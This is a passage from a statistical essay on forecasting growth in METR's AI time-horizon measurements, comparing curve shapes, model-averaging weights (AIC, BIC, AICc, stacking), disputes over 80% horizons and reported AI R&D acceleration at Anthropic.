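- Linear, with two parameters, which means exponential growth in the time horizon.
- Quadratic, with three, which lets growth accelerate.
- Power-law, with three, which can accelerate or slow down depending on its exponent.
- Saturating, with four, which is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

Moss compared the shapes using a leave-one-out score, which sums the log probabilities the model assigns to each result when predicting it from the others. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and results, was 0.067 for all four shapes.

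This is a weak test for choosing a trend. Leaving out one GPT-5 result still leaves many others, which determine the estimate of GPT-5's ability almost regardless of the curve. Leaving out all results for the latest AI models and predicting their abilities would be a better test, but it would provide only a handful of cases.

With the linear trend, the doubling time was 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1), or 131 days (113 to 155). METR's estimate was also 131 days, with a slightly wider interval (107 to 161). METR's current figure of about 3.6 months is just below Moss's interval, but it comes from different tasks and includes later AI models.

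The trend shapes give similar estimates for the past but different forecasts. Moss calculated when each shape would reach a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. The 125-year level is associated with the AI Futures Project's automated coder. The table gives the mean date and 95% credible interval for each.

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
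| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power-law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic fits give mean dates that are 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. At 125 years, the linear interval excludes the mean dates of both accelerating shapes. Forecasters using these fits have to choose between the shapes almost entirely by judgement.

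Moss's linear trend reaches a one-month horizon a year later than the seven-model example does, even though the doubling times are the same. Most of the difference probably comes from the length of a month. The example uses 167 working hours, while Moss's figures imply something close to a calendar month of 730 hours. He put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes in February 2025, and his linear trend for the same measure reaches one month 48 months later. At 4.3 months per doubling, the horizon would by then be about 800 hours. Going from 167 to 730 hours takes 2.1 doublings, or about nine months. On the example's definition, Moss's linear trend would reach one month around December 2027.

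### What the intervals leave out

Moss warns that all his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as known. METR's public task table gives an average time for each task, which hides the differences between individual attempts. ErnestScribbler's later reanalysis suggests that uncertainty in the human times matters more for single horizons than for the trend.

Korenblit, a data science student, found METR's records of individual attempts and added the missing layer to Moss's model. A heavy-tailed t distribution predicted the human times best, followed by the lognormal and then the Weibull, which Moss had suggested. The Weibull fit poorly because a few attempts took far longer than the rest, even on a logarithmic scale, where the Weibull's long tail is on the fast side. Korenblit also assumed larger errors in experts' time estimates, which changed the results little.

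The intervals also assume that the AI models' deviations from the trend are independent. Moss's margin for the growth rate is about 16%, compared with 37% for the seven-model example, partly because he used more AI models. The extra models would narrow the margin much less if progress were a random walk.

Each interval also depends on which curve is fitted. When Moss added the older AI models from METR's first suite, the data had a bend that no single smooth trend fitted well. Korenblit tried a broken line that bent in early 2024 and was more than seven times as steep afterwards, but it fitted only slightly better than a straight line.

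Moss had AI coding tools choose the priors and didn't test alternatives. He expected the amount of data to make the priors unimportant. That is reasonable for the abilities of AI models that have attempted hundreds of tasks, but one of his results shows that the priors do matter for the shape of the trend. When he fitted a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a particular date (a finite-time singularity), the posterior for that date barely moved from the prior, so any forecast of the date from this fit would essentially repeat the prior. The data were more informative about whether growth is slowing, since the power-law fit gave little support to exponents that would make growth slower than exponential.

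### The dispute over 80% horizons

Many uses of AI need more than a 50% chance of success, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. If tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. Moss's "typical" horizon is the length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty. His "marginal" horizon is the length at which it completes 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The two are equal at 50%, but at 80% the marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it.

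For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. He concluded that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. His estimated dates for 80% horizons are below, as means with 95% credible intervals.

| Shape and milestone | Typical | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one month | February 2029 (July 2028 to October 2029) | October 2030 (December 2029 to October 2031) |
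| Quadratic, one month | February 2028 (May 2027 to February 2029) | January 2029 (December 2027 to August 2030) |
| Power-law, one month | April 2028 (August 2027 to June 2029) | June 2029 (May 2028 to February 2031) |
| Linear, 125 years | December 2032 (October 2031 to March 2034) | August 2034 (April 2033 to February 2036) |
| Quadratic, 125 years | February 2030 (August 2028 to July 2032) | December 2030 (February 2029 to December 2033) |
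| Power-law, 125 years | September 2030 (February 2029 to June 2033) | September 2031 (September 2029 to March 2035) |

The choice of definition moves the linear dates by 20 months, because 21 is 4.7 doublings above 0.8 and each doubling takes 4.3 months. Moss writes in the summary that the choice moves the dates by no more than about a year, which is roughly true of the accelerating shapes but not the linear one.

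A METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits each success curve to all tasks of a given length, hard and easy, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. Moss withdrew his claim that METR had measured the typical horizon, but doubted that METR's figure matched either definition.

The researcher also questioned the size of the gap between the typical and marginal horizons. Moss's chart showed them at about 110 and 5 minutes for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. A rough calculation supports the objection. With a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and a typical 80% horizon of 110, a spread in difficulty of the size Moss reported would give a marginal horizon of about an hour. Differences in discrimination between tasks could shorten it further, but they would have to account for most of the gap.

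Barry, who works with METR, built his own Bayesian model. He agreed that the marginal definition was right, but his 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss's spread in difficulty was too large because it included errors in the estimated human times. Barry calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. By METR's later figures, noise in the human times explains only about a fifth of the variance in Moss's spread, so these errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The dispute leaves 80% horizons much less certain than 50% horizons but hardly affects the growth rate.

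### What more attempts can fix

Suppose an AI model succeeds in half its attempts at one-hour tasks. It might have an even chance on each task, or it might always complete half the tasks and always fail the others. Distinguishing these cases takes at least two attempts per task, because both attempts succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% of the time in the second.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) works out what repeated attempts can reveal about such differences between tasks, and cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data. In that analysis, the horizon for succeeding four times out of four was on average 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. It would be more than ten times shorter if all tasks of the same length had the same success rate and the success curve were as shallow as METR's for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the uncertainty about whether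 an AI model will complete a task therefore comes from which task it gets.

Attempts and tasks together determine an AI model's position on the ability scale, but they don't add data points to the trend. If 14 AI models each attempt 228 tasks eight times, they produce about 25,000 results, and the trend layer still has only 14 abilities to fit.

In the seven-model example, doubling the number of tasks would halve the measurement variance, from 0.24 to 0.12, but shrink the margin for the growth rate by only about 7%. Doubling the number of AI models over the same period would shrink it by about 40%, if their deviations were independent. Extra attempts at the same tasks would help even less than extra tasks, because an AI model's attempts at a given task usually all succeed or all fail.

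### One slope for all AI models

A joint model can also make better use of scarce data by sharing parameters across AI models. METR's standard method fits each AI model's success curve separately, even though the slope is hard to estimate for the strongest models, which fail few tasks.

In METR's March 2026 note, Barry compared the standard curve with eleven alternatives. These included curves with thicker tails, a curve that never rises above 99.5% success, and several smoothing methods that assume no formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable choices, and the 80% horizons differed by a factor of two.

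The logistic curve with a single slope for all AI models predicted held-out task families best, by both squared error and likelihood. Letting each AI model have its own slope apparently added more noise than information.

Separate slopes can also lower a model's horizon when its results improve. When Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. Removing them let the curve fall more steeply at the long end, where there were few tasks to constrain it.

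Horizon estimates are also less sensitive to errors in the human times when the slope is shared. Barry's rough correction for these errors lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% with the standard curve, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and by 6% with the shared slope, to 7 hours 51 minutes. Before the correction, the two estimates differed by more than three hours.

If all AI models share one slope, each model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about a fifth in Barry's fit. The doubling time is therefore the same at both success rates. An analyst who thinks AI models' reliability is improving faster than their capability would need to let the slope change over time.

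### Joint models without a trend

Nguyen and Fithian shared more than the slope. They fitted two models to the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. In the simpler one, the success probability is

σ(θⱼ − β · f(log₂ tᵢ))

where β is the shared slope and f is a flexible rising curve, called a spline, that converts human time into difficulty for AI models. All 26 AI models share the same f. Separate splines for each AI model had not improved on the shared-slope curve in METR's tests, probably because each one had too little data.

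Their second, fuller item-response model gives each task and each task family its own deviation from f, and lets the size of these deviations depend on task length. It also allows for correlation between attempts by the same AI model at the same task. They fitted it by maximum likelihood, without priors.

Both statistical models were tested by predicting each of five groups of task families from the other four. They did better than the shared-slope curve on all twelve measures of accuracy, and the shared-slope curve did better than METR's standard method on eleven. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the three success curves are nearly the same.

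Neither model uses release dates, so their ability estimates are a fairer check on the shape of progress than Moss's. An analyst still has to fit a trend to the estimates afterwards and carry their uncertainty into that fit.

After rescaling, the abilities from the item-response model match METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, which is closer than the same model's own time horizons. METR's straight trend may therefore describe ability more accurately than it describes the length of tasks AI models can complete. If ability rises steadily, horizons should jump between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty changes little with task length. Moss looked for this kind of curvature and judged a straight relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time good enough.

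An analyst could also estimate task difficulty first and then relate it to human completion time. *BRIDGE* (2026) fits an item-response model to benchmark results and then aligns the estimated difficulties with human completion times, because timing people on every new benchmark is expensive. Nguyen and Fithian tried a similar two-step version, and it did nearly as well as their joint fits.

Any such conversion from ability to time has to extend beyond METR's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours, to give a date for a one-month horizon. One month is 167 hours, which is 2.5 doublings further, or nearly 11 months at Moss's growth rate. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with length at the same rate. AI models would take about five months to get from 30 to 167 hours if difficulty rose half as fast over that range, and about 21 months if it rose twice as fast.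 Results on the existing tasks can't show which rate is right, because none of those tasks is long enough.

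## Averaging over curve shapes with explicit weights

Moss's four curve shapes fit past data about equally well but give different forecasts. An analyst who publishes the interval from only one shape leaves out the differences between those forecasts. Model averaging includes them, and explicit weights let readers see how much each shape counts and try other weights.

### A mixture of forecasts

Suppose each curve shape k gives a probability distribution pₖ for the milestone date, and the analyst gives it a weight wₖ, with the weights adding up to one. The combined forecast is a mixture:

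p(date) = w₁ · p₁(date) + w₂ · p₂(date) + …

To simulate it, the analyst picks a shape at random according to the weights, draws a date from that shape's distribution, and repeats. If shape k has mean date μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, and μ is the weighted average of the means, the variance of the mixture is

Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The left-hand sum is the uncertainty within shapes, which an ordinary interval already covers. The right-hand sum is the disagreement between shapes, which is zero when an analyst uses only one shape. Hoeting, Madigan, Raftery and Volinsky gave an equivalent formula in their 1999 tutorial on Bayesian model averaging. They argued that ignoring the choice of statistical model makes analysts overconfident.

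Moss's published dates show how large the disagreement can be. Suppose a forecaster gives the linear trend half the weight and the quadratic and power-law trends a quarter each. The standard deviation for each shape is roughly the width of its 95% interval divided by 3.92.

| Milestone | Mean date | Standard deviation within shapes | Between shapes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | About 1 May 2028 | 4.3 months | 4.6 months | 6.3 months |
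| 125 years | May 2031 | 9.8 months | 14.2 months | 17.2 months |

Disagreement between the curve shapes makes up 53% of the variance for the one-month milestone and 68% for the more distant one. The mixture's 95% interval for the one-month milestone runs from about May 2027 to April 2029. That is 23 months wide, compared with 14 months for the linear trend alone. Averaging the limits of the three shapes' intervals would give a range of about 17 months, because it ignores how far apart their predicted dates are.

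### A straight line against a quadratic

The weights were easy to choose in that calculation because they were simply made up. Many analysts would prefer to get them from the data. In the seven-model example, the obvious rival to the straight line is a quadratic:

y = 4.20 + 3.18u + 0.93u²

Here u is the number of years since October 2024, the centre of the data. The quadratic's doubling time falls from more than three and a half years in March 2023 to 69 days in November 2025. The quadratic cuts the sum of squared errors from 4.60 to 1.97 and reaches 167 hours in mid-August 2026, more than 13 months before the straight line does.

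A quadratic never fits worse than a line, since it becomes one when the curvature is zero. Information criteria therefore add a penalty for each extra parameter. The common ones have the form

n · ln(SSE / n) + penalty

where n is the number of points, SSE is the sum of squared errors and lower is better. The number of parameters, k, includes the size of the scatter, so it is three for the line and four for the quadratic. The penalties are:

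- 2k for AIC, the Akaike information criterion
- k · ln n for BIC, the Bayesian information criterion
- 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) for AICc, a version of AIC for small samples.

A curve whose score is Δ above the best one gets a weight proportional to exp(−Δ/2).

| Criterion | Line: penalty and score | Quadratic: penalty and score | Quadratic's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 6.0 and 3.1 | 8.0 and −0.9 | 88% |
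| BIC | 5.8 and 2.9 | 7.8 and −1.1 | 88% |
| AICc | 14.0 and 11.1 | 28.0 and 19.1 | 2% |

The quadratic's better fit lowers its AIC and BIC by 6.0 before the penalty for its extra parameter. AIC adds 2 for that parameter, and BIC adds 1.9, the natural logarithm of the seven data points. BIC's penalty exceeds AIC's only with eight or more data points, so its reputation for favouring simpler curves does not hold here.

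AIC estimates how well a curve would predict new data from the same process. Any curve fits its own data too well, so AIC adds a penalty of 2k, where k is the number of parameters. This correction is accurate only in large samples, so AICc adds a second penalty, which is divided by n − k − 1, where n is the number of data points. With seven AI models and four parameters, that divisor is just two, which makes the second penalty large. The total AICc penalty is then 14 points higher for a four-parameter curve than for a three-parameter one. This gap falls to 4.7 points with twelve models and 3.2 with twenty.

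With seven points, AIC selects the quadratic over the straight line if it cuts the squared error by 25%, but AICc requires a cut of 86%. The actual cut is 57%. If the true trend were straight with independent normal errors, AIC would select the quadratic in about 31% of data sets and AICc in fewer than 1%. Under the same assumptions, the quadratic would cut the squared error by at least 57% in 8% of data sets.

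AICc has the better justification of the two with so few points, but its weights are sensitive to small changes. An analyst who forgets to count the scatter as a parameter gets a weight of 37% for the quadratic instead of 2%. Adding Claude Opus 4.6 as the eighth point raises the weight from 2% to 23%, mainly because AICc's penalty falls quickly between seven and eight points.

### Other sources of weights

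Bayesian model averaging weights curve shapes using their marginal likelihoods. A shape's marginal likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data, averaged over the prior for its parameters. A flexible shape spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so the marginal likelihood penalizes flexibility without a separate penalty term. Each shape's posterior weight is proportional to its marginal likelihood times its prior probability.

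BIC approximates this calculation in large samples, but the approximation is poor for seven points. If the prior for the curvature is centred on zero and contains as much information as one average data point, roughly as BIC implies, an exact calculation gives the quadratic a weight of 67% rather than 88%. With a prior ten times as wide, the weight falls to 24%, although the fitted curve hardly changes. A vague prior is therefore not neutral when the analyst compares shapes.

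BIC weights also assume that the shapes were equally probable beforehand. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* called BIC "a bit arbitrary" as a way to build in prior opinions about the shapes, and suggested stating prior odds, such as four to one in favour of a straight line, and updating them with marginal likelihoods. With those odds, the quadratic's weight in the example would be 65% using BIC's approximation and 33% using the exact calculation.

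Stacking chooses weights by held-out prediction. The analyst leaves out each AI model in turn, fits both curves to the others and records the probability density each curve gives to the left-out model's horizon. The analyst then chooses the weights that maximize the mixture's total log score. Yao, Vehtari, Simpson and Gelman developed stacking for Bayesian forecasts in a 2018 paper. Unlike marginal likelihood, stacking doesn't assume that one of the candidate curves is true, but it does assume that predicting the left-out points resembles the forecasting task.

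In the example, stacking gives the quadratic 76% of the weight, even though its advantage in squared error shrinks from 57% to 5% when each point is held out in turn. Most of the quadratic's support comes from the early AI models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Leaving out the last AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, is the test most like a forecast, and the quadratic predicts it poorly. Fitted to the other six AI models, the quadratic predicts a horizon of more than 19 hours and the line predicts 4.4 hours. The measured horizon was 5.3 hours.

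Equal weights don't have to be estimated from the seven data points, but they depend on which curve shapes are on the list. Two of the four shapes in Moss's list can accelerate, so together they would get half the weight. Adding a third such shape would raise that share to 60% without any new evidence.

| Weights from | Quadratic's weight | Average of the two curves' dates |
|---|---|---|
| AIC or BIC | 88% | Early October 2026 |
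| Stacking | 76% | November 2026 |
| Exact marginal likelihood | 67% | Late December 2026 |
| Equal weights | 50% | March 2027 |
| AICc | 2% | September 2027 |

These averages span almost a year, although they all come from the same seven AI models and the same two curves.

Later results have favoured the line. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, between the line's prediction of 7 hours and the quadratic's 18. By 20 November, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update, the line implied 32 hours and the quadratic about 600. METR's figure of about a working week is much closer to the line's, but it is still inside the quadratic's 95% prediction band, which starts at about 11 hours.

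### A shape that never reaches the milestone

Suppose the forecaster using Moss's dates also gives 25% weight to a curve that levels off below one month, and scales the other weights down to a total of 75%. The probability of reaching the milestone then never exceeds 75%, so the 97.5th percentile is "never" and the 95% interval has no finite upper end. The median moves only from June to August 2028.

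Any weight above 2.5% on such a curve leaves a 95% interval with no finite upper end, and any weight above 10% does the same to an 80% interval. At a weight of 25%, only intervals with less than 50% probability are finite on both sides. The mean date and the variance formula also stop being useful. The forecaster can still give the probability that AI ever reaches the milestone, here 75%, and the range of dates if it does.

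Levelling-off curves are hard to weight because the data barely constrain the ceiling until growth has slowed. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's horizons and puts its inflection point, where growth in hours is fastest, at 6 June 2025. The paper leaves open whether progress will plateau. An S-curve of this type is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the longest horizon METR had measured by then was about two hours, which suggests a ceiling of roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within a year, so that ceiling was probably too low. But an S-curve with a higher ceiling could fit the same data, so a new record can rule out one ceiling without ruling out the S-curve shape.

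That S-curve is also fitted to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR's trend line is fitted to minimise errors in the horizon's logarithm. On the original scale, a one-hour error counts the same at any horizon, so the longest horizons dominate the fit. An analyst has to put both curves on the same scale before comparing their scores.

Two flat levels fit the seven-model example slightly better than a straight line, with a squared error of 3.46, but they also never reach the milestone. If the date of the jump counts as a parameter, the two levels and the line have about the same AIC. In a mixture of the line, the quadratic and the two levels, the AIC weight on the two levels would be 11%, enough to leave an 80% interval with no upper end. Few people believe that AI progress stopped in 2025, so it is right to reject this curve, but the reason for rejecting it comes from outside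 the seven data points.

### Testing for acceleration on several measures

Epoch AI compared a larger set of eight shapes in April 2026, using four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index and an index based on the benchmark WeirdML V2. The shapes included a straight line, a quadratic, a line with a possible break, a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a finite date, and a "reasoning split", which fits separate lines to reasoning models and other AI models.

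To imitate forecasting, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later AI models, then added one more observation to the fitting data and repeated the process. For time horizons, the first fit used data up to January 2024. Before comparing the curves, Epoch AI chose the average error over the next six months as its main score. It also repeated the analysis with four ways of preparing the data, because developers now release AI models more often, which can look like faster progress.

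The reasoning split did best across three of the four measures. On those three, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other AI models. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2.

Epoch AI then checked how stable the winning curves were by dropping single observations or blocks of data. A curve joined the set of best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. For each accelerating measure, several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a single growth rate. The test therefore gives better evidence that growth accelerated than of how it will continue. A line that became steeper once and a curve that keeps getting steeper can have similar errors over six months but give very different milestone dates.

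In the seven-model example, adding the reasoning split to the list of candidates moves the AIC average nearly nine months later, from early October 2026 to late June 2027. The split fits separate lines to the three early AI models and the four from 2025, which reduces the squared error to 0.27. AIC gives it 99.7% of the weight, with the line and the quadratic sharing the rest. AICc gives it almost no weight, because its four coefficients and scatter term make five parameters for only seven points.

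Other tests estimate when a trend broke. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its index became 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The LessWrong post fitted a straight line and a broken line to METR's record-setting AI models, and BIC favoured the broken one. To check how stable the result was, the post repeated the fit thousands of times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the points. The median break date was late April 2024, but the middle 90% of dates ran from the start of 2023 to mid-May 2024.

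A break date that uncertain can't show what caused the break. The first AI model trained to reason at length, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, after nearly all of the estimated dates. Searching for the best break date also makes it easier for the broken line to fit noise, and BIC's penalty for one extra parameter doesn't fully correct for this.

### A break at one developer

The largest recent estimate of acceleration concerns Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen Anthropic staff. The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

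According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

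The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty within one analysis, while the range of 1.1 to 2.9 is the spread of estimates across analyses. METR used its judgement about both to reach an overall estimate of about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. This resembles an averaged forecast, but it has no explicit weights that a reader could change.

Critics have fitted other curve shapes to the same break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public AI models alone could support a one-off jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no lasting change in slope. He argues that the unreleased AI models in METR's data rule this out. He also notes that a recent estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when they were included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as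 before also matched the data quite well.

The choice of curve shape affects the forecast. dprkay gives METR's recent trend as 29 points a year, so the earlier trend was about 15. If the whole change was a one-time jump rather than a faster trend, a forecast one year ahead should be about 14 points lower than METR's line gives.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, later added another explanation. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each developer may therefore have had a single speedup from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's arriving later. In that case, the frontier has not accelerated twice, and a steeper straight line would be a better forecast than a curve that keeps accelerating.

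METR instead attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which would make further acceleration more plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress would require AI to make researchers' labour about four to nine times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. Better AI could then speed up research further, but new ideas also become harder to find, so productivity has to keep rising just to maintain the faster pace. Her argument supports giving some weight to an accelerating curve, but how much depends on which effect is stronger. Outsiders can't settle this from the published data, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

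### METR's case for a single straight line

Kwa and colleagues kept to a plain exponential, which is a straight line on a log scale, because they expected a more complex curve to fit the noise in data from only 12 frontier AI models. AICc supports their caution. With 12 points and an R² of 0.96 for the straight line, a quadratic would need an R² above 0.973 to get a better AICc score.

Their data did show the AI model o3 above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and they wrote that growth in 2024 and early 2025 might be faster. A METR researcher who replied to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* still guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the whole period since 2019. When Moss added the older AI models, the scores of his four shapes differed by at most about three points.

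Fitting only a line gives every other shape zero weight, which is a stronger claim than preferring the line. Even if a quadratic didn't improve the fit to 12 points at all, AICc would give it 9% of the weight and BIC would give it 22%. If the quadratic's dates are mostly earlier than the line's, a weight of 9% is enough to move the early limit of a 95% interval, because only 2.5% of the probability lies before that limit. Readers who see only the line's interval can't tell that the analyst set the quadratic's weight to zero.

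But averaging doesn't guarantee better coverage. The weights and the curves come from the same few points, so a data set that bends upwards by chance gives the quadratic both too much curvature and too much weight. In 2012, Turek and Fletcher proposed intervals that average the tail probabilities of the candidate fits, as a mixture does. In 2016, Kabaila, Welsh and Abeysekera calculated the exact coverage of these intervals for two nested regressions, such as a line and a quadratic. In their examples, the intervals performed better than those computed after selecting one model, but were little better than the ordinary interval from the larger regression.

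In the seven-model example, the larger regression is very uncertain. Its coefficient on u² is 0.93 with a 95% margin of 1.11, so the data are compatible with growth that is slowing.

### Equal fits and missing shapes

If two shapes give the data the same marginal likelihood, their posterior odds equal their prior odds, however much data there is. Moss draws this conclusion for METR's data and tells forecasters that "your priors rule here". His worked scenario starts with a forecaster who believes in acceleration and splits the weight equally between the quadratic and power-law curves. These weights come from the forecaster's view of how AI progress works, not from the fit.

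Small differences in fit can also produce misleadingly extreme weights. Moss's leave-one-out scores differed by up to about six points, and converting six points directly into weights gives odds of 400 to one. But each score is a sum over thousands of predictions about individual task results, and the difference between two scores has sampling error. Yao and colleagues recommend accounting for that error before calculating weights.

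The true trend may not be among the candidate curves. Bayesian weights then tend to concentrate on the candidate whose predictions are closest to the truth, even if it is badly wrong. If one wrong curve scores better than another by an average of 0.1 log units per observation, the odds in its favour are two to one after seven observations and about 22,000 to one after a hundred. The interval narrows as observations accumulate, but only because the other curves have lost their weight.

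Stacking can give weight to several wrong curves if a combination predicts better than any of them alone, but it can't produce a forecast that none of its candidates supports. In the example, any weighted average of the line's and the quadratic's central dates falls no later than September 2027, although a return to METR's long-run growth rate would put the milestone in August 2028.

A forecaster can reserve some weight for unlisted curve shapes and choose a wide range of dates for them by judgement. If 10% is reserved and half of that goes to dates later than any listed curve allows, the reserved part alone determines the upper end of a 95% interval.
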